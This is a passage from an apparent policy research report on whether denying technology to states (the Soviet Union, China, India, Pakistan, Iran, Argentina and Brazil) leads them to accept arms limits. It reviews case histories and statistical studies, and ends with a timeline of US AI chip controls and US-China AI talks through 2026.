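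Pakistan's argument has changed little since. Akram's successor in Geneva, Bilal Ahmad, told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025 that a treaty banning only the production of bomb material "will remain a non-starter" (Ahmad 2025, *Statement by Permanent Representative of Pakistan to the UN in Geneva*). Five months earlier, India and Pakistan had fought a short conflict in which India struck Pakistani air and missile bases. Ahmad said the two countries had held no formal talks on nuclear and conventional confidence-building since 2012, and he repeated an offer of mutual restraint that Pakistan first made in 1998. Another ambassador linked the exemption for India with "selective, cost-free proposals" for a production cut-off (Associated Press of Pakistan, *Non-proliferation regime undermined by discriminatory waivers amid growing nuclear dangers*). SIPRI's yearbook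 reports that Pakistan continued to accumulate bomb material in 2025.

Pakistan took its turn as president of the Conference on Disarmament in August 2026. *Pakistan Assumes Presidency of the United Nations Conference on Disarmament* (2026), by Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the test ban treaty among the Conference's great achievements, though neither Pakistan nor India has signed it.

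## Iran: denied suppliers, a hidden enrichment programme and the 2015 nuclear deal

Iran signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, the year India decided to stay out of it. The treaty recognised Iran's right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Iran, unlike India, accepted safeguards on all its plants. But from the early 1980s the United States pressed every supplier to refuse Iran nuclear equipment, including equipment that inspectors would have monitored, because it did not believe Iran would keep its promise to forgo nuclear weapons.

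### Cancelled contracts

The Shah, who ruled Iran until 1979, planned to build some 23,000 megawatts of nuclear power in twenty years. In the mid-1970s a German firm began two reactors at Bushehr, and a French firm agreed to build two more. According to the Oxford Research Group's *Chronology of Iran's Nuclear Programme*, the contracts included fuel to start the reactors and ten years of refills. Iran also reportedly invested $1 billion in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in France. But it could not buy an enrichment plant of its own. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, attributes this to pressure from the United States, which was then Iran's ally.

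The 1979 revolution ended the contracts, partly by Iran's choice. Iran had paid about $3 billion for Bushehr when its new government withheld further payment, and the Germans left when one reactor was nearly complete (World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*). The parts for the French reactors stayed in France, which used them in one of its own power stations.

Suppliers turned Iran away when it tried to revive its nuclear programme in the mid-1980s. Einhorn and Samore, who both worked on the American policy as officials under President Clinton, call it a "virtual nuclear embargo" in *Heading Off Iran's Bomb* (2002). They think West Germany refused to resume work at Bushehr mainly because it distrusted the revolutionary government and Iran was at war with Iraq. Washington then pressed the other suppliers one by one, and at one point urged Australia not to help Iran even with medical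 isotopes.

| Supplier | What Iran wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Completion of the Bushehr reactors | Refused in the 1980s |
| Argentina | A small reactor, for $18 million | Stopped the shipment in February 1992 and later settled with Iran out of court |
| China | Two power reactors and a uranium conversion plant | Gave up both by 1997, but Iran obtained the plant's design |
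| Russia | One Bushehr reactor and a centrifuge enrichment plant | Built the reactor, dropped the enrichment plant in 1995 |

Russia was the hardest supplier to dissuade. Its atomic energy ministry signed an $800 million contract to finish one Bushehr reactor in January 1995, and American officials then discovered a secret protocol that added an enrichment plant. Yeltsin cancelled the enrichment plant after Clinton protested in May, but he kept the reactor contract. Russian officials pointed out that Washington had just promised North Korea similar reactors.

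### The purchases from Khan

Iranian officials later told inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that they had decided in the mid-1980s to buy enrichment technology on the black market because they could not get it openly. They bought it from a network run by A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who led Pakistan's enrichment programme using designs stolen from a European consortium. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes Iran as his first major customer.

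The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007) gives the fullest account of these purchases. In February 1987 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation asked the prime minister to approve the project and keep it fully confidential. That year the network delivered drawings and, by Iran's account, parts of two dismantled centrifuges of an early type, the P-1. Only three researchers worked on them until 1993. Between 1994 and 1996 the network sent more equipment, most of which Libya had ordered. The parts were so poor that in 1996 the network gave Iran drawings of a better machine, the P-2, as compensation. Iran did not test P-1 centrifuges successfully until the end of the 1990s.

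The inspectors found Iran's account of the 1987 purchase consistent with their other information, but said they could not yet judge what the programme was originally for. The delivery included instructions for casting uranium metal into hemispheres, a shape used in bombs. Iran said it had not asked for them. In 2015 the agency concluded that, before the end of 2003, Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to building a nuclear explosive. Refusals may explain why Iran bought centrifuges from smugglers, but they do not show that it wanted them only for electricity.

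### When a state can build its own centrifuges

About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. The rest are nearly all uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. Because each machine separates so little, engineers link many together in cascades.

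If no uranium-235 were lost, enriching a thousand atoms of natural uranium would leave 200 atoms at the 3.5 per cent used in power reactors, 35 at 20 per cent, and about eight at the 90 per cent used in weapons. Most of the work therefore comes early. *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks weapons programmes, puts uranium at 20 per cent about nine-tenths of the way to weapons grade. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and can do so faster if it has more machines or starts with a larger stock of enriched uranium.

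Scott Kemp, an MIT engineer and former State Department adviser, thinks supply controls can no longer keep centrifuge technology from most states. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined how twenty countries developed centrifuges. He argues that nearly any state can build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that suppliers could control, and that secret plants are very hard to detect. He concludes that governments have to address why states want nuclear weapons. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. He made an exception for states that cannot run a research programme, such as Libya and possibly Iraq, where controls can make internal weaknesses worse.

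Iran is mixed evidence for Kemp's argument, because it had foreign drawings and parts and still took about ten years to get the basic centrifuge working. Its efforts were small for most of that time, however, so the delay does not show how long a determined programme would have taken. The uranium conversion plant at Esfahan supports the argument better. Iran built it from the Chinese design, and between 2004 and 2011 it produced 371 tons of the gas that centrifuges need.

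Export controls had more effect on more advanced centrifuges. An Iranian contractor who worked on the P-2 from 2002 obtained 150 of the special magnets the machine needed, but suppliers cancelled the contractor's orders for tens of thousands more. Iran did not begin installing a centrifuge derived from the P-2 at its main plant until February 2013. Einhorn and Samore had warned in 2002 that Iran could pass a "point of no return" within a few years, after which it would need no foreign help. They agreed with Kemp that denial would eventually stop working, but thought cutting off Russian help immediately could still gain time for diplomacy.

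### From suspension to 19,000 machines

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, with room for more than 50,000 centrifuges. Iran denied testing centrifuges with undeclared uranium from China, then admitted it. In October 2003 it agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. At first it kept making centrifuge parts, but it broadened the suspension twice in 2004.

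In March 2005 Iran proposed to the Europeans that it would keep enriching uranium permanently, under limits. They wanted Iran to stop enriching altogether, partly because it had hidden the programme for so long. On 1 August Iran announced that it would restart the Esfahan plant, and early in 2006 it resumed enrichment. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions that December.

By November 2007 Iran had installed 2,952 centrifuges at Natanz, and by late 2008 almost 5,000. It was also building a plant inside a mountain at Fordow, which President Obama made public in 2009. In November 2013 Iran had about 19,500 machines installed across the country (Nelson 2013). Roughly half were enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program*. Installation had almost stopped since Hassan Rouhani became president that August, and Nelson wrote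 that many observers saw this as a sign that Iran wanted a deal. In November Iran accepted an interim agreement that halted enrichment to 20 per cent.

### The 2015 limits and the purchasing channel

Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July 2015. Iran had offered similar kinds of limits ten years earlier. Hossein Mousavian, who was the Iranian negotiators' spokesman at the time, describes some of them in the Arms Control Association's *The Iranian Nuclear Dispute* (2013).

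| Subject | Iran's offers, 2003–2005 | Agreement of 2015 | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 5 per cent | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Enriching machines | Enough for its reactors' contingency fuel needs | 5,060 of the oldest type, at Natanz only | 10 years |
| Enriched uranium | Export it all or turn it into fuel rods | Stock of no more than 300 kg | 15 years |
| Inspection | Additional Protocol, with inspectors always on site | Additional Protocol, and monitoring of uranium ore and centrifuge parts | 20 years for parts, 25 for ore |

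The ceiling in the 2005 offer was based on fuel needs, so it could have allowed a very large plant. Fuelling a single reactor the size of Bushehr would have taken more centrifuges like Iran's than the 50,000 planned for Natanz. The 2015 deal limited a programme that already existed. Iran stored thousands of centrifuges under seal, stopped enriching at Fordow and shipped most of its 8.3 tons of low-enriched uranium to Russia. The Wisconsin Project estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from a few months. In return, the other parties lifted most nuclear-related sanctions.

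As part of the exchange, the parties also created a ten-year procurement channel for goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists. A government whose firm wanted to sell such an item to Iran sent a request to the UN Security Council, which passed it to a commission of the deal's parties. The commission had up to 30 working days to recommend an answer, which took effect unless the Council rejected it within five more. Ordinary power reactors and their fuel did not need this approval. The seller's government or the IAEA, depending on the item, could check how Iran used it.

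The channel gave Iran a lawful way to buy goods it had previously smuggled. It also gave Iran a seat on the commission that reviewed each request, a role no denied state had in a supplier regime. The channel helped the other parties detect cheating, because any purchase of listed goods outside it broke the agreement. Governments sent it only a few dozen requests in its first years, partly because many firms and banks still feared American sanctions.

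### Did denial bring Iran to the agreement?

American officials had long argued that technology denial was working. John Barker of the State Department told senators in October 2000 that it had slowed Iran's programmes, raised their costs and "bought additional time" (Washington File's *State Nonproliferation Official on Russian Arms Talks* (2000)). He was defending his own policy two weeks before an election, but the poor centrifuge parts and cancelled magnet orders support his claim. A centrifuge plant from Russia would almost certainly have saved Iran several years.

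It is harder to show that the time gained made Iran willing to accept limits. The sanctions that probably weighed most on Rouhani's government were economic punishment rather than technology denial. They hit Iran's oil sales and banks in 2012 and cut its oil exports roughly in half, and Rouhani won the 2013 election promising relief. Iran had also enlarged its programme fourfold between 2008 and 2013, while sanctions tightened. The United States changed its position too, accepting in 2013 that Iran would keep some enrichment. Iran had been asking for this since 2005, when sanctions were far lighter, so the 2012 sanctions better explain why it agreed to cut its programme deeply than why it agreed to talk.

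Iran accepted the 2015 deal even though it could supply itself, because the other side was by then withholding much more than nuclear technology and the deal let Iran keep an enrichment plant.

Iranian officials blame denial for their refusal to give up enrichment. The IAEA's *Communication dated 1 August 2005 received from the Permanent Mission* (2005) reproduces a note in which Iran listed broken contracts and withheld nuclear material, and insisted that no incentive would make it surrender the technology. Mohammad Javad Zarif, who later negotiated the 2015 agreement as foreign minister, made the same case as ambassador to the United Nations. In *An Unnecessary Crisis* (2005), he wrote that relying on foreign fuel would leave Iran's reactors hostage to suppliers' "political whims". India's experience at Tarapur shows that this fear was reasonable.

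The argument has weaknesses. The Shah wanted enrichment before anyone cancelled a contract, and Russia had agreed to supply Bushehr with fuel for the reactor's whole life, which a few thousand old centrifuges could not have replaced. But Iran kept to this position under presidents with very different outlooks and at great economic cost. The history of refusals probably did not give Iran's leaders the idea of enriching uranium, but it gave them a justification that Iranians of most political views could accept, which made it very hard to get Iran to agree to zero enrichment.

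Denial also encouraged secrecy. Iran said in the 2005 note that it had kept its programme quiet to avoid further restrictions, and Zarif described a "vicious cycle" of restrictions, concealment and black-market buying. But Iran also hid uranium and enrichment tests that its safeguards agreement required it to declare, so in 2005 the Europeans doubted that inspectors could police a small enrichment programme. Iran later built Fordow in secret, and because of this record of concealment the parties wrote unusually intrusive monitoring into the 2015 agreement.

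Kemp's argument made that monitoring more important. During the 2014 negotiations, Jenkins used it in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* to question whether deep cuts in centrifuges were essential. If Iran could build a secret plant, cutting the number of machines at Natanz would not prevent that, but monitoring the workshops that made centrifuge parts might expose the plant. The cuts still mattered because they lengthened the time Iran's known plants would need to make bomb material.

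### The collapse of the agreement

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored US sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran waited a year before it began to exceed those limits. In 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, a level from which little further work is needed to reach weapons grade. Just before the strikes of June 2025 it had about 440 kg of this uranium, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

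Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet, and the United States joined on 22 June. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. In August Britain, France and Germany triggered the 2015 agreement's "snapback" procedure, which restored the earlier UN sanctions on 28 September. *Against the misuse of the snapback mechanism* (2025), an opinion article in The Jakarta Post, called this a misuse that would do "irreparable damage" to Europe's credibility. Russia and China also rejected the snapback. The restored resolutions again required Iran to stop enriching and barred states from supplying the technology, so the purchasing channel closed a few weeks before it was due to expire.

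Ford (2025) argued for gaining leverage over Iran to restart talks on lasting limits. The pressure since then has produced talks but no settled limits. The United States and Israel fought Iran again in 2026, and in June Washington and Tehran signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). The two governments disagreed almost at once about inspections. Vice-President J. D. Vance said Iran had agreed to invite inspectors back (AFP's *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US* (2026)). An Iranian spokesman denied any new commitment the same day, according to the state broadcaster (Press TV's *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision* (2026)). Two days later, Iran insisted that visits to the enrichment sites would have to wait for a final deal (AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will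 visit Iran sites* (2026)).

In November 2026 the IAEA reported that its only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr reactor. Iran attributed its refusal to allow others to security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information (EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026)). Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspections suggests that a country whose nuclear sites had just been bombed would refuse them. Iran's explanation may also be an excuse, because it has not accounted for its highly enriched uranium.

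Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, took a harder line in Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026), saying on 7 December that Iran's own experts could rebuild the damaged plants and that its Supreme Leader had not authorised talks. He has an obvious reason to exaggerate his organisation's abilities, but Iranian engineers have built these plants before, and bombing did not destroy their knowledge. Any new limit would also have to start with an inventory of the missing uranium, which inspectors cannot make without Iran's help.

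## Do the patterns hold across more countries?

Iran accepted its deepest cuts only after it had learned to enrich uranium, and the Soviet Union and China also waited until they had much of what they wanted. Three states could share that sequence by chance, so the twelve episodes below involve eight states, counting Russia separately from the Soviet Union. The years run from the start of denial to the state's first substantial commitment.

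| State and period | What suppliers withheld | Did the gap last? | What the state accepted | Years | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1950–1972 | Computers, electronics, machine tools | In electronics, but not in missile numbers | Freeze on missile launchers, limits on missile defence | 22 | Parity in launchers |
| Soviet Union, 1980–1987 | Exceptions to the embargo | In electronics | End of intermediate-range missiles, with inspectors | 7 | New leader, Pershing missiles, economic decline |
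| China, 1959–1996 | Soviet bomb technology | No, first test in 1964 | Test ban, signed but not ratified | 37 | Nearly complete arsenal, reputation |
| China, 1985–1997 | American reactors | No, others sold them | Export pledges | 12 | Summit diplomacy |
| China, 1987–1992 | Missile technology, later satellites | No, China made its own missiles | Export pledges, loosely kept | 5 | Isolation after Tiananmen |
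| Russia, 1992–1993 | American space business | No, Russia made its own rockets | Missile export rules | 1 | Lack of money, wish to join Western institutions |
| India, 1974–2008 | Reactors and fuel | In fuel, but not in bombs | Safeguards on eight more reactors, export pledges | 34 | Washington's wish for a partner |
| Pakistan, since the 1970s | Nuclear trade without full safeguards | No | No limit on bomb material | – | India's larger stocks |
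| Iran, mid-1980s–2015 | Reactors and enrichment plants | For some years | Deep cuts, with inspectors | About 30 | Oil and banking sanctions |
| Brazil, 1975–1991 | Centrifuges | No, own enrichment by 1987 | Mutual inspections | 16 | End of rivalry with Argentina, economic reform |
| Argentina, 1978–1991 | Enriched uranium | No, own enrichment by 1983 | Mutual inspections | 13 | End of rivalry with Brazil, economic reform |
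| Argentina, 1987–1991 | Parts for the Condor II missile | Largely | End of the missile | 4 | Debt, wish for American goodwill |

In eight episodes the denied state accepted some limit on its own weapons or nuclear programme, and in seven of those it was already making the weapon or material being limited. Three other episodes produced only export pledges, and Pakistan accepted nothing. The time between denial and acceptance ranged from one year to 37, with no usual delay.

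Seven out of eight is weaker evidence than it seems. That order of events is partly to be expected, because governments seldom negotiate over weapons that the other side has no prospect of making. The episodes are also not independent, since the same leaders and quarrels recur in several of them. Argentina and Brazil are useful because they had little to do with the superpowers' bargaining.

### Argentina and Brazil

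Argentina and Brazil were each other's rivals, not rivals of the states that denied them technology. Both countries were under military rule in the 1970s, and both refused to join the NPT because it favoured the five recognised nuclear powers. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with plants for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. The Netherlands, a partner in the European centrifuge consortium, objected to exporting centrifuges, so Brazil got an unproven enrichment process instead. The 1978 American law that disrupted Tarapur's fuel supply also cut off enriched uranium for Argentina's research reactors.

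Both countries then built enrichment plants in secret. Argentina announced its plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, in November 1983, weeks before military rule ended. Brazil's navy developed centrifuges in a programme outside safeguards, and President José Sarney announced its success in September 1987. Argentina took about five years to supply itself, and Brazil took about twelve.

Brazil and Argentina accepted limits gradually. Their military governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, after settling a dispute over dams on the Paraná river. In 1987 and 1988 Sarney and Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, visited each other's enrichment plants. Their successors, Fernando Collor and Carlos Menem, signed an agreement in July 1991 that banned all nuclear explosives, including "peaceful" ones. It also created a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's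 plants. That December both governments accepted full IAEA safeguards.

The agreement let both countries keep enriching uranium. It also treated them as equals, which the NPT did not. The two countries made each other a promise they had refused to make under the treaty. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

Suppliers had more success with missiles. Argentina's air force was developing the Condor II with Egypt and Iraq. The missile was meant to carry about 500 kg roughly 1,000 km. The project depended on European firms, and from 1987 the members of the Missile Technology Control Regime restricted what those firms could sell. Menem's government cancelled the missile in 1991 over the air force's objections. Argentina joined the regime in 1993, two years before Brazil.

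The Condor II is the only one of the twelve episodes in which denial kept the technology gap open and the state then gave up the weapon. Other factors also contributed. Argentina had just been through hyperinflation, Egypt had pulled out of the project, Iraq had lost a war, and Menem wanted Argentina to be Washington's closest partner in the region.

### Economic reform, debt or denial

Etel Solingen gives denial a small part in decisions like these. Her paper *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994) argues that governments that want to open their economies accept nuclear limits more readily than governments that rely on protected industries, state companies and the armed forces. Reformers need foreign lenders and investors, who dislike suspicious nuclear programmes. They also have reason to cut the budgets of groups that oppose reform. Menem and Collor fit this description well.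 Both began selling state companies and lowering tariffs soon after taking office, and both signed the 1991 agreement within about two years of taking office.

Her theory explains the last step better than the earlier ones. Argentina's military government cut tariffs in the late 1970s while it was secretly building its enrichment plant. Brazil's generals protected domestic industry but still signed the 1980 agreement, and Alfonsín and Sarney opened their plants to each other while both economies were heavily protected. The fading rivalry and the civilian presidents' wish to control their armed forces better explain the agreement and the visits.

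Debt is part of Solingen's explanation, but it was not enough on its own to produce restraint. Argentina and Brazil both fell into a debt crisis in 1982. Argentina still unveiled its enrichment plant in 1983 and then began work on the Condor II, and Brazil got its centrifuges working in 1987. Creditors had leverage throughout the 1980s, but it had more effect once governments wanted to reform.

A new threat of denial helps to explain the timing. In August 1990 West Germany, which was supplying power reactors to Argentina and Brazil, announced that it would require customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear plants, with a few years' grace for existing contracts. In November Menem and Collor declared that they would negotiate such safeguards with the IAEA. The refusals of the 1970s had led both countries to build plants closed to inspectors, but the 1990 threat probably helped to open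 them. It had more force because both governments risked losing unfinished reactors and could accept its terms without giving up enrichment.

The changes of president may also have mattered in themselves. Argentina and Brazil went from generals to elected presidents and then to reformers within a decade, so their case fits Solingen's argument equally as well as Vaynman's argument about political upheaval, which New Books Network outlines.

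### What statistical studies find about sanctions

Studies of many countries depend less on a few unusual cases. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, analysed a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, and the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have failed to stop existing programmes but have deterred other states from starting them. A state that depends on the United States for trade, aid or protection can anticipate the penalty, so it never starts a programme. The states that do start one have little to lose, so sanctions appear ineffective against them.

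The raw numbers fit this account. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen states began bomb programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did in the decades after. Miller's 2018 book found that sanctions ended a running programme in 3 of 22 cases, or 14 per cent, according to reviews by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) in *Roundtable XI-9*. South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea did not give way, but South Korea and Taiwan did, because they had started before Congress passed its laws and had not expected punishment.

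The reviewers found the argument convincing but pointed out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began work at almost the same time as the American laws. A study that compares the years before and after 1976 can therefore hardly separate the effect of threatened sanctions from that of technology denial. The NPT might also account for part of the change, although Miller's result held when he controlled for membership. His measure of dependence raises another doubt because it includes American troops stationed in a country, and a government that hosts them has less need of its own bomb.

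Sanctions and technology denial also work differently. Miller studied threats to take away trade, aid or protection that a state already had, whereas denial withholds something from the start. Jacob (2023), a dissertation on Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran, distinguishes sanctions that limit a programme's resources from those that change a government's motives. Denial acts mainly on resources, so it can slow a programme without making leaders want it any less.

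Miller also concluded that rewards work less well than punishments, but Andrew Coe, one of the reviewers, disagrees. He argues that a reward for stopping creates the same kind of incentive as a penalty for continuing, so it should work whenever it is generous and the state believes it will get it only by stopping. Coe thinks rewards failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to get them anyway. In 1993, China similarly got a reward before it had changed its position, when Washington exempted satellites from its missile sanctions.

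A state also has little reason to accept limits if it expects the penalties to continue after it complies. CNAS (2019), an American think tank, pointed out that Washington had punished Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya even after they took steps to limit their nuclear programmes.

### Nuclear help and dependence on suppliers

If denial slows the spread of weapons, help should speed it up. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this with more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that states that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the odds.

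In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig counted only "sensitive" help, meaning help with bomb design, large transfers of weapons material, or plants for enrichment and reprocessing. Six suppliers gave such help to twelve states, and Kroenig found that it was an important cause of proliferation. China's Soviet-built nuclear industry and Iran's purchases from Khan are examples.

These two studies make the best statistical case for denial. However, they compare states that received help with all others, including both states that suppliers turned away and states that never asked. The comparison therefore cannot show how a state reacted to a refusal, or whether it later became more willing to sign a treaty.

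Miller reached a more reassuring result about power reactors in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). States with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek the bomb, or to get it once they sought it. He suggests this is because buying reactors brings foreign engineers, intelligence agencies and inspectors into contact with the programme, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to discover. He also suggests that these states have more to lose if suppliers cut them off. Fuhrmann's agreements cover much besides power reactors, so both findings may be correct.

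Miller's second reason suggests that suppliers lose leverage when they refuse to sell anything, because they can threaten to cut off only their customers. West Germany had influence over Argentina and Brazil in 1990 because it had kept building their reactors. The United States had much less over Iran, to which it had sold no nuclear equipment since the revolution.

The success of rewards also depends on timing. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Inducements*, argues that offers to "buy out" enrichment and reprocessing are likely to succeed only before a country has built the plants. The United Arab Emirates and Taiwan agreed to do without them in return for American nuclear cooperation, but Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia resisted the same terms. Argentina, Brazil, India and Iran also support his argument, because each had its own plants by the time it reached an agreement and kept the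 right to run them.

### Inspections and the kind of weapon

A government may want an agreement and still refuse it because of what inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman add a second condition to their model for deals that need inspectors. The inspected state must have too little to gain from cheating in secret, as in a deal without inspections, and the two sides must also prefer the deal to breaking it openly:

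1 + δA − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Each round of the dispute is worth 1 in total, so the right-hand side is the value of all rounds together. The term 1 + δA is the most the inspecting state could expect if it turned on the other, where A is its prospects in a war or arms race after its inspectors had learned what they could. The remaining terms give what the inspected state could expect if it threw the inspectors out and armed. As before, k is the cost of arming, λ is the chance that arming succeeds, and W and V are the state's prospects with and without new weapons. If what the two sides could expect from these alternatives adds up to more than the total, no bargain can satisfy both.

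Denial raises k, which makes a deal easier. But it also leaves a state with shortages and improvised substitutes that it would rather hide, so inspectors learn more and A goes up. Coe and Vaynman do not discuss denial, but one of their examples shows how weakness can lead a state to refuse inspections. Britain opposed inspections of its forces between the world wars partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks were. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that some stocks had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know.

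The same great powers limited their large warships in 1922 and 1930, because spies and newspapers could follow a battleship's construction for years. Coe and Vaynman use the INF treaty to show how a change in inspection rules can rescue a negotiation. In 1980–83 the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at its own plants. In 1985–87 negotiators settled on monitoring Votkinsk and the Utah plant, which was safer because a sensor could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of others. Soviet political leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. This is another explanation for why Gorbachev accepted inspectors, and it does not involve COCOM.

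The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three settings, which also include Iraq after 1990, account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how large the races were, but not that fear of inspectors caused that much spending.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) extended the argument to 29 episodes covering 24 military technologies, counting a technology more than once if it changed enough over time. They examined how easily an observer could tell each technology's military use from its civilian use, and how widely the armed forces and the economy used it. Wide use makes inspections riskier because an inspector who comes to check one weapon will see many other things.

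| Can observers tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | Episodes | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily | Narrowly | 2 | Agreements, as on long-range missiles after 1970 |
| With difficulty | Narrowly | 6 | Some agreements, with intrusive inspection for nuclear plants |
| Easily | Widely | 16 | Many agreements, with little or restricted inspection, as on warships |
| With difficulty | Widely | 5 | Almost none, as on drones, cyber weapons and satellites after 1970 |

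The cleanest comparison here is between anti-satellite weapons and missiles. The superpowers failed to ban anti-satellite weapons in talks in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. A spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one, and Washington did not want Soviet inspectors examining its satellites. Yet the two governments signed SALT II in 1979 and the INF treaty in 1987. Moscow was subject to technology denial during all these negotiations, so denial cannot explain why they agreed on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons.

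Another of their comparisons is weaker. They argue that the missile freeze proposed in 1964 failed because Soviet missiles were hard to tell from space rockets, which used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 American intelligence could easily tell them apart, and SALT I followed. Coe and Vaynman instead credit better satellites. Both explanations assume that the 1964 offer was a real attempt to reach an agreement, which Garthoff doubted. The Soviet Union's wish for parity is at least as good an explanation.

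Vaynman and Volpe's data do not allow a direct test of denial. They left out manufacturing methods and components such as microprocessors because states do not arm themselves with these alone, but these were the main things COCOM withheld. They also counted supplier regimes as arms control agreements, so the data include pacts among exporters to refuse missile parts alongside treaties that bind the denied state itself.

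### How the choice of cases could produce the pattern

None of these studies measures whether a government became more willing to negotiate after suppliers had refused it a technology. Fuhrmann, Kroenig and Miller studied which states seek or get nuclear weapons. Kaplow (2014) used violations of the nuclear non-proliferation rules to test whether a regime's past record affects later compliance, and found strong support for this. But he studied how states behave under existing rules. Coe and Vaynman, and Vaynman and Volpe, come closest because they explain which agreements governments reach, but they do not compare states that were denied technology with states that were not.

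Miller's selection effect could also distort conclusions drawn from the twelve episodes. Suppose that suppliers refuse a technology to 20 states. Fourteen depend on the suppliers, so they drop their plans and sign the limits they are asked to accept. The other six build their own plants, and four of them accept limits many years later. A historian who studied only those six would conclude that denied states accept limits after they achieve self-supply, even though 14 of the 20 accepted limits much earlier without building plants.

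South Korea is one such state. It ratified the NPT in 1975 and gave up the purchase of a French reprocessing plant early the next year, under heavy American pressure and before it could make any bomb material. North Korea, by contrast, froze its plutonium plants in 1994 in return for promised reactors, and tested a bomb in 2006 after that bargain had collapsed.

The sequence of denial, self-supply and then accepting limits may therefore apply only to states that suppliers could not easily hurt. These would include the Soviet Union and China, which traded little with the United States when they first refused limits. The sequence would not apply to American allies, because their dependence on the United States gave Washington influence that had little to do with any particular machine.

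A better test would start with every refusal of an important technology, whatever happened next. It would compare the refused states' responses to each later offer of arms limits with those of similar states that had not been refused. The hardest part would be judging whether an offer was serious, because governments sometimes make proposals they expect the other side to reject, as Washington did over MIRVs in 1970.

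## US controls on AI chips and Chinese positions in AI talks, 2022–2026

China now trades heavily with the United States, as it did not in the 1960s, and has the money and engineers to replace much of what it cannot buy. Since October 2022 the United States has denied China the most advanced chips for training and running large AI models. The two governments have met a handful of times since then to discuss the dangers of AI, but none of those meetings has limited what either country may build, train or use.

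| Date | Chip controls | AI talks and related Chinese steps |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First rules on advanced chips and chipmaking machines | None |
| October–November 2023 | Tighter rules, 17 October | China signs the Bletchley Declaration, 1 November; the two presidents agree to hold AI talks, 15 November |
| May 2024 | No major change | First intergovernmental meeting on AI, in Geneva |
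| November–December 2024 | New limits on memory chips and machines, 2 December | Statement in Lima on human control of nuclear weapons, 16 November |
| January–May 2025 | Diffusion rule issued in January, withdrawn in May; licences for the H20 chip from April | China launches an AI safety network; no talks |
| July–December 2025 | Washington allows the H20 again, then the stronger H200 | No AI talks |
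| May 2026 | Licensed H200s fail to arrive | Beijing summit: agreement to hold an AI dialogue |
| September 2026 | No relief announced | Washington summit: AI dialogue and incident channel |
| November 2026 | Rule on remote access, 16 November | Shenzhen summit, 19 November: "minimum guardrails" |

### Rules and reversals

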